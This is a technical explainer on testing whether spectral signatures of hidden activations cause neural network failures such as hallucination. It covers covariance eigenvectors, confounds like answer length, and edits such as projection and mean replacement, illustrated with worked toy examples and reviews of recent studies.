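# Testing spectral diagnoses of model failure by editing leading eigenvectors of hidden activations

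## What a spectral signature is, and why it does not establish a cause

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of a text (a word or part of one) or every position in an image. These vectors are the network's hidden activations. In a language model, each vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, so researchers often summarise a batch of activations by its spectrum, which lists how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

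A network's spectrum sometimes differs between when it fails and when it succeeds. Such a difference is a spectral signature of the failure. A spectral diagnosis is the stronger claim that this difference, or the directions behind it, causes the failure. Researchers can test the stronger claim by removing, replacing or amplifying the leading directions, or by reshaping the whole spectrum, and then measuring the failure again. Most of the direct evidence from such tests dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it has appeared only in preprints. Many other studies report a signature without testing whether it causes the failure.

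### From activations to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher records $N$ activations from one layer, each with $d$ coordinates, and stacks them as the rows of an $N \times d$ activation matrix. Subtracting from every column its own average gives the centred matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N} X^\top X .$$

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that $C$ stretches or shrinks without turning, so $Cv = \lambda v$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. These eigenvectors are called the eigen-directions of the activations, and the one with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component (PC1).

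Software usually reaches the same result by a singular value decomposition, which factors the centred matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the eigen-directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values $\sigma_i$, with $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its share of the variance, and the spectral entropy measures how evenly the shares fall:

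$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{S}.$$

For example, the four activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) average to zero. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and PC1 lies along the first coordinate. The eigenvalues' shares of the total variance are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 and an effective rank of 1.38. If both eigenvalues were 5, the total variance would be the same, but the entropy would be 0.693 and the effective rank would be 2, the maximum in two dimensions.

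Swapping the two coordinates of every point leaves the eigenvalues at 9 and 1 but moves PC1 to the second coordinate. The spectrum therefore gives the amount of variance along each principal component but not the component's direction. Two runs of a network can have identical spectra and quite different leading directions.

The numbers also depend on conventions that differ between papers. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) measures dimension by the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which is 1.22 for eigenvalues 9 and 1. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) computes effective rank from unsquared singular values, which gives 1.75 for the same toy data. Skipping the centring step also changes the result. If 10 is added to the first coordinate of all four points, their spread stays the same, but the uncentred matrix has eigenvalues 109 and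 1 and an effective rank of 1.05.

### What a diagnostic claim looks like

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) calls a drop in effective rank a "spectral signature" of dimensional collapse, the state in which activations occupy only a few directions. The phrase does little more there than name the pattern. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a master's thesis on compressing networks and detecting their errors, makes a stronger claim, describing unusually large eigenvalues as "carriers of causal information". *Student Guides Teacher* (2026) interprets low effective rank during mathematical reasoning as a "reasoning collapse", in which the model stays inside a narrow subspace and explores too little of the rest to correct itself. This causal explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in the pilot study is a measurement, which does not establish a cause.

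*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucination (fluent but false output) using only spectral measurements of a model's activations. It was built for language and vision-language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. As the model generates text, the software joins the activations of several layers into one long vector for each new token. The vectors of the most recent tokens form a matrix, which serves as a sliding window over the text. From each window's eigenvalues, the software computes 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the spectral entropy, and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is the spectrum that pure random noise would produce. A small recurrent classifier, a network that processes the features in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier steps, converts them into a score for the answer.

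The usual measure for such a score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With its best classifier, EigenTrack reached 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucination, depending on the model, and 0.86 to 0.96 for detecting questions from an unfamiliar domain. On LLaMa-7B, it reached 0.89 for hallucination, compared with 0.87 for the strongest rival tested. These results are good for a detector, but EigenTrack did not edit any activations, so they don't show whether the spectrum helps produce the false answers.

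EigenTrack does not centre its covariance, and the paper cites layer normalisation as the reason for treating the activations' mean as near zero. But layer normalisation subtracts the mean across the coordinates of a single token, so the mean across tokens can still be large. As in the toy case above, a shift in that mean changes the spectrum even when the spread stays the same.

The direction of the signature also varies across studies. EigenTrack's hallucinated answers had higher spectral entropy than factual ones, whereas *Student Guides Teacher* associates failure with low effective rank. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) found that, in language models under continued training, rank rises or falls depending on how the model fails. A model can also perform well with a lopsided spectrum. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) includes an image classifier that reached 90.35% accuracy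 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a stable rank of about 1.05 to 1.19. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so the leading direction held at least 84% of that sum. The paper concludes that low rank is not pathological in general, and it declines to infer from the extreme cases that training dynamics cause the collapse.

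*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) provides some of the weaker evidence that spectral signatures can detect failure. It proposes that images a classifier gets wrong show more "spectral drift", or change in the spectrum between successive layers. The spectrum here consists of Fourier frequencies rather than eigenvalues, but the inference from signature to failure is the same. In a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, average drift was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones. With 10,000 images, that difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but very small. Arunan reports a Cohen's d, the gap between the averages in units of standard deviation, of about 0.16. If the values follow bell curves, a randomly chosen wrong prediction would show more drift than a randomly chosen right one about 55% of the time.

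The full detector, which adds other features to drift, averaged an AUROC of 79.0 ± 25.3% over three training runs. The runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one did no better than chance. Removing the Fourier features from the 90.9% run raised its score to 95.8%. Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different numbers of epochs, but the comparison does not support the idea that drift makes the detector work.

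### Four explanations of the same correlation

A reliable correlation between a spectral signature and a failure is compatible with four explanations. The leading directions may carry the cause of the failure. Something earlier may cause both the spectrum and the failure. The failure may come first and change the spectrum. Or the pattern may come from the particular sample of prompts, runs or settings and be absent from a larger sample. The literature contains concrete cases of the last three.

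EigenTrack's training data contain an obvious candidate for a common cause of both the spectral signature and the hallucination. For each passage of text, the team used the genuine question and an unrelated one generated by another model, and labelled answers to the unrelated question as hallucinated. An unrelated question changes what the model processes from the first token onward, and it also makes a false answer likely. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising a mismatch between question and passage, whether or not the spectrum plays a role in producing the answer.

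Answer length is a more general candidate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on factual questions and found that effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.76 and 0.80 respectively. For EigenScore, a measure built from the eigenvalues of several answers to one question, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89. Part of this is nearly automatic, because a longer answer adds rows to the activation matrix, which can then span more directions. When the prompts included worked examples, length alone detected false answers about as well as effective rank did (average AUROC of 0.671 against 0.678 for Llama, and 0.693 against 0.697 for Mistral).

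Controlling for length helps, but it does not establish a cause. Borodin and colleagues studied text-to-speech models, which tend to lose count when a phrase repeats many times. They paired each repetitive sentence with a control of equal word count in which no word appeared twice in a row. With six or more repetitions, the models spoke 94.3% of the controls exactly right but only 18.2% of the repetitive sentences. In the median model, effective rank grew 0.46 times as fast on the repetitive text as on the controls. Length cannot explain these differences, but repetition may slow the growth in rank and disrupt the counting through separate mechanisms. The team had started from a causal account in which repetition drives the model's internal states together until nothing can recover the count. That account requires a contraction factor below 1, but the measured values ran from 21.0 to 347.7.

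A failure can itself change the spectrum, because a language model takes its own earlier words as input and an error in one sentence shapes the activations of the next. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and suggests that early mistakes may cascade into further elaboration. If so, failure would make the answer longer, and the extra length would alter the spectrum. This explanation is especially hard to rule out for the pilot study in *Student Guides Teacher*, which selected runs that were both wrong and more than 4,000 tokens long. A model that has spent thousands of tokens returning to the same idea will plausibly produce similar activations, and therefore a low effective rank, whether or not spectral concentration contributed to the original mistake.

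Timing can weaken this explanation. EigenTrack's accuracy rises sharply within the first few tokens, before an error is visible in the text, and Vera measures activations before the model emits any token. Neither design rules out a common cause, which can be present in the prompt from the start. Vera describes the relation between these metrics and accuracy as correlational.

A difference between groups of activations can be an artifact of the sample. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, provides a clear example. Korun gave GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) three groups of prompts meant to induce three kinds of hallucination: vague openings, ambiguous phrases, and questions about things the model could not know. Korun then whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every retained eigen-direction had the same variance,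 and measured how evenly each activation resembled 40 clusters. (This is an entropy of cluster membership, which is different from spectral entropy.) With 15 prompts per group, the groups differed significantly in 90% of 20 runs. With 30 prompts per group, they did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance at the conventional significance threshold.

Each of the twenty runs used a new random seed to generate text from the same prompts, so their agreement could not show whether the effect was peculiar to those prompts. Korun traced the vanished effect to the first 16 principal components, which hold 98.0% of the variance. The component analysis covered only the 15-prompt set, so the disappearance is direct evidence about the whitened space as a whole but only indirect evidence about those 16 components. One other measure, similarity to the closest cluster, kept the same sign in all 20 runs at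 30 prompts for one pair of groups, but it was significant after correction in only 40% of them.

A correlation can also depend on which training settings are sampled. In deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act from rewards, *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that falling rank correlated closely with falling performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found the same correlation over a narrow range of settings but not over a broad one, which included agents with collapsed rank and excellent scores.

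A small sample can produce a low effective rank by itself. As Vera notes, a centred matrix of $N$ activations has rank at most $N-1$. *Student Guides Teacher* uses windows of 64 tokens and treats an effective rank far below the activation dimension $d$ as evidence of concentration. When $d$ is in the thousands, every 64-token window has an effective rank far below $d$, including windows from correct runs.

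### What an intervention adds

Better sampling can expose a chance pattern, and matched controls can rule out particular common causes one at a time. An intervention tests the causal claim more directly. The experimenter holds the input and the network's weights fixed, changes the activations only along the suspected direction, and lets the computation continue. If activity along that direction causes the failure, the edit should change how often the failure occurs. If an unrelated question or a long answer causes the failure in some other way, the edit leaves that cause in place and the failure should persist. It should also persist if the pattern is only an after-effect of the error. If the pattern arose by chance, editing it should have no consistent effect on new inputs.

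An earlier cause may work through the direction, as when a confusing prompt shifts activations along PC1 and that shift produces the error. The edit should succeed in that case, because the direction is a link in the causal chain. But a large enough edit may disrupt a network in any direction, so a change in behaviour means little without comparison edits of the same size in other directions. A null result is also ambiguous if the network holds the same information in several places.

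Borodin and colleagues say that only an intervention would help establish the cause of the miscounting. They tried activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run. It failed its positive control, a check on a case where the method ought to work, and they leave the cause open. Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) got further in *Meltdown*, which studies models that reconstruct 3D surfaces. They found that spectral entropy rose as the output approached fragmentation but did not cause it. Entropy is one number computed from all the eigen-directions, and many different edits would change it by the same amount, so testing a spectral diagnosis requires choosing which directions to edit.

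## Choosing which directions to test

The leading eigenvector of a network's activations depends on which matrix the researcher decomposes. Researchers usually decompose the covariance matrix of all recorded activations. To look for the cause of a failure, they could instead use activations from the failing runs alone, or the differences in activations between failing runs and similar successful runs. These matrices can have different leading eigenvectors, so a successful edit along one eigenvector is no evidence about the others.

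### Three matrices and their leading directions

Let $h_i$ be the activation of run $i$ at a chosen layer and token position, with average $\mu$ over all $N$ runs. The set $F$ contains the $N_F$ failing runs, whose average is $\mu_F$. Some experiments also match each failing run with a passing run on the same or a similar input. This gives $M$ pairs, each with a difference $d_i = h_i^{\text{fail}} - h_i^{\text{pass}}$. The three candidates are then

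$$C_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad C_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{i\in F}(h_i-\mu_F)(h_i-\mu_F)^\top, \qquad C_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} d_i d_i^\top .$$

Suppose four prompts each have one passing and one failing run. The passing activations are (3, 0, 0) twice and (−3, 0, 0) twice. The failing ones, in the same order, are (3, 4, 5), (3, −4, 5), (−3, 4, 5) and (−3, −4, 5). The first coordinate might encode the topic, which both runs in a pair share. The second varies among the failures, and the third is 5 higher in every failing run.

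| Matrix | Eigenvalue along coordinate 1 | Along coordinate 2 | Along coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | **9** | 8 | 6.25 |
| Failing runs only | 9 | **16** | 0 |
| Differences | 0 | 16 | **25** |
| Differences, after subtracting their average | 0 | **16** | 0 |

The leading eigenvector of the covariance of all activations is the direction that varies most across the sample, whether or not it relates to failure. Here that direction corresponds to topic. The covariance of the failing runs alone describes how failures differ from one another. It misses the third coordinate because every failing run has the same value there, so subtracting the mean removes it. A direction that varies a lot among failures may also vary a lot among successes, so this matrix is hard to interpret without the passing runs for comparison.

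Taking differences cancels whatever the two runs in a pair share, including the topic if the runs are well matched. If the researcher paired failing and passing runs at random, the topic would contribute 18 on average instead of 0, because the variance of a difference between two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances.

A diagnosis also determines which matrix the tested eigenvectors should come from. EigenTrack, for example, computes its signature from a sliding window of tokens within one answer. If an edit along the leading eigenvector of $C_{\text{diff}}$ reduced hallucination, that would support a claim about the difference direction, but it would leave open whether EigenTrack's spectrum is related to the cause of hallucination.

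### Spectral Representation Filtering

In *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025) used the difference matrix to reduce object hallucination, in which a vision-language model describes objects that aren't in the image. Their data came from LURE, a captioning dataset that pairs each image with a model-generated hallucinated caption and a human-verified truthful one. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each caption's tokens and subtracted the truthful average from the hallucinated one. In all three models they tested, a few eigenvalues of the resulting $C_{\text{diff}}$ were far larger than the rest.

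Spectral Representation Filtering (SRF) shrinks the leading directions instead of deleting them. If the columns of $Q$ are the eigenvectors of $C_{\text{diff}}$ and $\lambda_j$ its eigenvalues, the filter is

$$P_\alpha = Q\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\alpha\lambda_1},\dots,\frac{1}{1+\alpha\lambda_d}\right)Q^\top .$$

The paper's rule sets the strength $\alpha$ so that the leading direction keeps 10% of its original size, which requires $\alpha\lambda_1 = 9$. This leaves 1% of the variance along that direction, not the 10% the paper states, because variance scales with the square of size. A direction with one ninth of the leading eigenvalue keeps 50% of its size, and one with a hundredth keeps about 92%. In the experiments, however, Ali and colleagues used $\alpha = 70$ on two benchmarks and $\alpha = 6$ on two others. The rule depends only on the eigenvalues, so it doesn't explain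 why the strength should change with the benchmark.

SRF applies the filter to the output weights of the feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 32. A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. SRF therefore reduces only what these blocks add along the leading directions. Contributions from earlier layers and from attention remain, so the edit is weaker than shrinking the activation itself.

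The team measured the result on CHAIR, a benchmark that counts captions that mention at least one absent object. The table gives the percentage of such captions for 500 images, averaged over three random seeds. Nullu is an earlier method that finds directions in a similar way and projects them out of the weights.

| Model | Unedited | Nullu | SRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.46 | 19.99 | 15.46 |
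| MiniGPT-4 | 28.06 | 25.66 | 17.80 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.60 | 16.39 | 15.40 |

The improvement over the unedited model is clear in all three cases. The advantage over Nullu is large for MiniGPT-4 but only about one point for mPLUG-Owl2, roughly the spread between seeds. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. On its hardest set, accuracy rose from 66.73% to 73.80% for mPLUG-Owl2, by only 1.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, and from 50.07% to 52.12% for MiniGPT-4, which is still close to guessing.

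The paper compares SRF with other correction methods and with variants of itself, but not with equal damping along random directions, so these intervention results don't show that the leading eigenvectors of $C_{\text{diff}}$ are special. Weakening the feed-forward output in any direction might make a model name fewer objects in its captions, and therefore fewer wrong ones. GPT-4's ratings of answers about 24 images count against this explanation. On a ten-point scale for detail, SRF raised the average from 3.58 to 4.82 for MiniGPT-4 and from 4.18 to 4.71 for mPLUG-Owl2.

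The results for different layers also complicate the causal explanation. Ali and colleagues varied which layers of LLaVA-1.5 they filtered and tested the model on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge as well as the image. The model scored 72.49% unedited and 75.46% with the full filter. Filtering only layers 16 to 24 gave 72.58%, and filtering only layers 24 to 32 left the score unchanged. Filtering only layers 8 to 16 did slightly better than either, at 72.84%. The paper concludes that hallucination directions arise mainly in the deeper layers, but these results fit that conclusion poorly, since filtering either half of the deep range alone doesn't help much.

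Another comparison in the paper replaces the eigenvectors of $C_{\text{diff}}$ with singular vectors of the difference matrix, which lowers accuracy from 75.46% to 75.28%. The two decompositions give the same directions, so the gap of 0.18 points must come from noise or from a difference in how the filter used the values. Ali and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the covariance captures structure that a singular value decomposition lacks.

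A follow-up changes how the filter ranks directions. SRF damps a direction according to how strongly hallucinated and truthful captions differ along it, even if truthful captions also vary a great deal there. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, therefore compare $\lambda_j$ with $\tau_j^2$, the variance of the truthful captions along the same eigenvector. Before an adjustable exponent, each direction keeps the fraction

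$$\gamma_j = \frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2+\lambda_j}.$$

SRF would treat two directions with $\lambda_j = 4$ the same way, even if their truthful variances were 36 and 1. The new formula would keep 90% of the first direction's size and 20% of the second's. The direction with the largest ratio $\lambda_j/\tau_j^2$ ranks first, even if another direction has a larger $\lambda_j$.

### Centring, token positions and matching

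In the toy example, subtracting the average difference changed which direction came first. The reason is that the uncentred matrix is the sum of two parts,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = C_d + \mu_d\mu_d^\top ,$$

where $\mu_d$ is the average difference and $C_d$ is the covariance of the differences around it. If every failure shifts the activations in the same way, the second part can dominate. Centring discards it. A researcher who suspects a constant shift should keep the average or test $\mu_d$ directly, whereas a claim about how failures vary calls for the centred matrix.

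Centring can have a large effect. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared activations in three language models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and counted how many components accounted for 95% of the sum of squared singular values. The average count was between 12 and 17 without centring, depending on the model. Subtracting the mean difference raised it to between 76 and 80. Most of the apparent concentration had come from a single shift common to all the inputs.

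SRF uses the uncentred matrix, so its leading directions may largely reflect a constant shift. To check this, Ali and colleagues subtracted $\mu_d$ from every activation, which raised A-OKVQA accuracy from 72.49% to only 72.75%. But subtraction preserves the differences between activations, whereas SRF shrinks them, so damping only the direction of $\mu_d$ would have been a closer comparison. There is a related mismatch in the follow-up, where Ali and colleagues derive their Wiener filter for differences with an average of zero but estimate the matrix without subtracting the average.

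The choice of token positions also affects which differences appear in the leading directions. SRF averages over a whole caption, which puts long and short captions on the same scale but dilutes local differences. Suppose hallucination changes the activations at 3 of a caption's 60 tokens. The average difference is then one twentieth of the local one, and its contribution to $C_{\text{diff}}$ falls by a factor of 400. A difference in writing style that affects every token is not diluted. Since a model wrote the hallucinated captions and people verified the truthful ones, style is a plausible rival explanation for the leading directions.

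Reading activations at a single, comparable position avoids some of these problems. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied language-model agents that stop before finishing a task without raising an error. They recorded the activation at the last token before each action, because every step has one, whatever the agent writes next. Excluding a text's first token can also matter, because a massive activation there can dominate PC1.

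Matched runs also need the same formatting. Researchers usually give the assistant model its chat template, a set of markers around the user's text, and the base model plain text. In Nakamura's comparison, using the template for both lowered the measured rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so much of the difference that a researcher might have attributed to training came from the template.

### Estimating directions that hold on new data

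Researchers should estimate the directions on one set of runs and test the edit on another. The differences within $M$ pairs of activations span at most $M$ dimensions. Projecting out that whole space makes the two activations in every pair identical at that layer and position, whatever caused the failures. If an edit repairs the same runs used to estimate its directions, those directions may therefore fit the runs without causing the failures. SRF partly meets this standard because it estimates its matrix on LURE and measures performance on other benchmarks.

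Reusing the same runs to build a detector and to score it can inflate the result. Naagarajan and Streif's detector measures how far a run's activations lie from those of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.842 when the successful runs being scored also helped define the reference. It fell to 0.781 on the same 165 runs when the researchers left each successful run out of the reference before scoring it. Only 21 of the runs were successful, so each one had considerable influence on the reference.

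A leading direction can also change between samples. In two dimensions, suppose that the true eigenvalues are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and that sampling error adds a term $e$ to the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. The leading eigenvector then rotates by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

The stability of a direction depends on the gap between its eigenvalue and the next, so a large eigenvalue alone does not guarantee it. An error of 0.5 rotates the leading eigenvector by about 3.6 degrees when the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, but by 22.5 degrees when they are 9 and 8.

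When several eigenvalues are close, comparing the space spanned by the top $k$ directions is more reliable than comparing the directions one at a time. A researcher can estimate the top $k$ directions on each half of the data, store them as the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$, and compute the overlap $\frac{1}{k}\lVert V_A^\top V_B\rVert_F^2$. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and averages $k/d$ for random spaces in $d$ dimensions.

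A gradual filter is less sensitive to unstable ordering of the eigenvectors than a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, SRF shrinks both directions by nearly the same factor, so swapping their order hardly changes the edit. A projection that removes only the first would remove a different direction after the swap. Ali and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason for keeping every direction in the Wiener filter.

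Statistics simpler than eigenvectors need less data. Naagarajan and Streif use the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate as their reference, and reducing the number of successful runs in it from 21 to 5 left the AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. That result does not carry over to eigenvectors, because they depend on the relations between thousands of coordinates.

### High variance and causal importance

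Even a stable leading direction may have little effect on the output. Let $y$ be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let $g$ be its gradient, which gives the change in $y$ for a small change in each coordinate. If $y$ responds roughly linearly, its variance splits across the eigen-directions $v_i$ of $C_{\text{all}}$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,(g^\top v_i)^2 .$$

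Each term is the variance of the activations along a direction multiplied by the squared sensitivity of the output to that direction. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1 and squared sensitivities of 0.1 and 4, their contributions are 0.9 and 4. The second direction contributes more despite its smaller variance, so ranking the directions by eigenvalue alone would put them in the wrong order.

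In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) states the same relation as importance = variance × sensitivity. The preprint studies how far researchers can compress language models, and one experiment tests whether GPT-2 still works with only its highest-variance directions. The model has 12 blocks, numbered from 0. Two of the 768 directions in the residual stream held 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati kept only the leading directions at blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

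| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (unedited) | 100% | 47 |

Discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled GPT-2's perplexity. Some of the damage may have built up over successive edits. In a separate experiment, Salfati replaced whole blocks with linear approximations, and each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks enough to make the next approximation worse. Even so, the low-variance directions clearly carry information that the model needs.

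The experiment kept the leading directions and removed the rest, whereas the usual test of a spectral diagnosis removes the leading directions. It shows that the leading directions are not sufficient for good predictions, but they could still be necessary, and removing them might raise perplexity at least as much as removing the rest did. The result is therefore no reason to expect that projecting out PC1 will be harmless, or that PC1 plays no part in a particular failure.

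Salfati's explanation also has a gap. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added a little noise along each direction and recorded the change in the model's next-token log-probability. Sensitivity was roughly equal across all 768 directions. Salfati infers that importance is spread broadly, but under the paper's formula, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as variance. Eight directions would then hold about 95% of the importance, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 3,441. A likely reason is that the response to small noise, averaged over tokens, poorly predicts the effect of deleting hundreds of directions at once.

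In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance directions at block 15 with the 128 directions that best predicted the output of the last block. The two sets overlapped by 4%. If Salfati measured overlap by the formula above, two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 3.1%. In that case, high variance was almost no guide to predictive value. The comparison also doesn't show whether either set of directions causally affects the output, because prediction is a form of correlation. In safety-tuned models, Nakamura found that directions with larger singular values do not always have larger effects on behaviour.

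Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report a stronger pattern, in which directions that represent concepts tend to overlap less with high-variance directions than random vectors do. They studied 27 concepts in 17 language models, using word pairs such as male and female terms or countries and their capitals. For each concept, they averaged the difference between the two words' final-layer activations to get a direction, then measured how much of its squared length lay along each eigenvector, starting with the largest eigenvalue. On average, the eigenvectors needed to account for half of that squared length held 92.6% of the variance, compared with 75.8% for random vectors. Three of the 17 models (two small Llama models and OLMoE) showed no such gap.

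Subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels any high-variance component the two words share, which could produce this pattern by itself. The same concern applies to every use of $C_{\text{diff}}$. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in some of the models using two methods without subtraction. One method trained a classifier to recognise the concept, and the other used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. They still found concepts concentrated in the low-variance directions.

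However, Acharya and colleagues measured variance in the unembedding weights, which convert the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, rather than in the activations. They also did not centre the matrix they built from these weights. A direction with a small eigenvalue in that matrix may have a large variance in the activations, so the finding is only indirect evidence about PC1. The finding also depends on the choice of vectors. When the team took the concept differences directly from the unembedding weights in four models, the concepts lay disproportionately along the high-variance directions.

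Acharya and colleagues originally aimed to carry a concept direction from one language to another, and their test of that method offers a useful design for spectral diagnoses. The method rescales activations with the eigenvalues $\Lambda$ and eigenvectors $U$ of the matrix $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$. They compared it with matrices $\Sigma_{\text{fake}} = V\Lambda V^\top$ that have the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors $V$. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrix beat ordinary alignment 50.3% of the time and the fake ones 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference), so the test found no evidence that the particular eigenvectors helped. This p-value concerns the transfer between languages, not whether concepts avoid high-variance directions. A similar test of SRF would keep its damping factors and apply them to random directions.

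High-variance directions may still be important for ordinary fluency. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into its parts along the top and bottom tenth of the eigenvectors and added each part to the model's activations at four layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance part by 223%. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B at moderate strengths, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B, and the team chose which strengths to report after seeing the full range. In the models that show the pattern, editing along a leading direction could disturb grammar and change a failure rate without affecting the cause of the failure.

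For failures themselves, Naagarajan and Streif compared the leading directions with the remaining tail. Their main data came from a Llama-3.1-8B agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. For each step, they measured the distance of the activation $h$ from the average $\mu$ of successful runs, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate:

$$z = \frac{\lVert (h-\mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

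They then computed this distance using only the top principal directions of the successful runs, and again using only the remaining directions. Most of the separation between failing and successful runs was in the remaining directions, although the paper does not give separate AUROCs for the two sets. Dividing by $\sigma$ may favour the remaining directions, since it gives low-variance coordinates as much weight as high-variance ones.

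A detector that used only the top direction did worse than one that used the full distance on four of five datasets. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where one direction was enough. Naagarajan and Streif also trained 18 sparse dictionaries, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, and looked for a single learned feature that identified failure. The best features separated the runs about as well as the best of an equal number of random directions, and none matched the full distance.

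The researchers did not edit any activations, so the tail may reflect the failures without causing them. But if the cause is similarly spread over many directions, removing PC1 could leave the failure unchanged even when the activations as a whole cause it. Editing only PC1 cannot distinguish this case from one in which that layer's activations play no causal role.

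## Removing, replacing and amplifying a direction, and the controls each test needs

A researcher can edit an activation's component along a chosen direction in three basic ways: set it to zero, set it to its average, or move it further from its average. These changes differ greatly in size, so they support different conclusions and need different comparisons.

### The edits as formulas

Let $v$ be the unit vector along the chosen direction, $h$ an activation and $\mu$ the average activation. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $v\cdot h$. To edit $k$ directions at once, the researcher stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$.

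| Edit | One direction | $k$ directions |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting out | $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$ | $h-VV^\top h$ |
| Mean replacement | $h-(v\cdot(h-\mu))\,v$ | $h-VV^\top(h-\mu)$ |
| Amplification by $\alpha$ | $h+(\alpha-1)(v\cdot(h-\mu))\,v$ | $h+(\alpha-1)VV^\top(h-\mu)$ |
| Keeping only these directions | $\mu+(v\cdot(h-\mu))\,v$ | $\mu+VV^\top(h-\mu)$ |

Projecting out, mean replacement and amplification change only the part of $h$ along the chosen directions. Keeping only those directions leaves that part unchanged and replaces the rest of $h$ with its average. The columns of $V$ must be perpendicular and have length 1. Eigen-directions already meet this condition, but a researcher using other directions has to make them perpendicular first, or the formulas will subtract their overlap twice.

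Suppose the component along $v$ averages 18 across runs, with a standard deviation of 2, and one activation has a component of 20. Projecting out $v$ changes the component to 0, which is nine standard deviations below the mean. Mean replacement changes it to 18. Amplification with $\alpha = 3$ triples the deviation from 2 to 6, giving 24. The three edits move the activation by 20, 2 and 4 units respectively.

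Projecting out therefore deletes the differences between runs and also shifts every run by about 18 units, to a value that ordinary inputs would almost never produce. If the failure then disappears, either change could be responsible. Mean replacement deletes the differences without the shift. PC1 describes variation around the average, so mean replacement is usually the closer test of a diagnosis based on the covariance matrix. The two edits are the same only when the average component is zero.

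The choice of average also affects the result. If the component along the direction averages 18 in passing runs and 24 in failing runs, a sample with equal numbers of each averages 21. Replacing a failing run's component with 21 moves it, on average, only halfway to the passing average. A researcher who wants to rescue failing runs should use the passing average instead.

Papers do not name these edits consistently. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model commits to answering in one language, describes its edit as projecting out a component and zeroing a coordinate. But its formula subtracts only the coordinate's deviation from the average, so the edit sets the coordinate to its average (mean replacement) rather than to zero.

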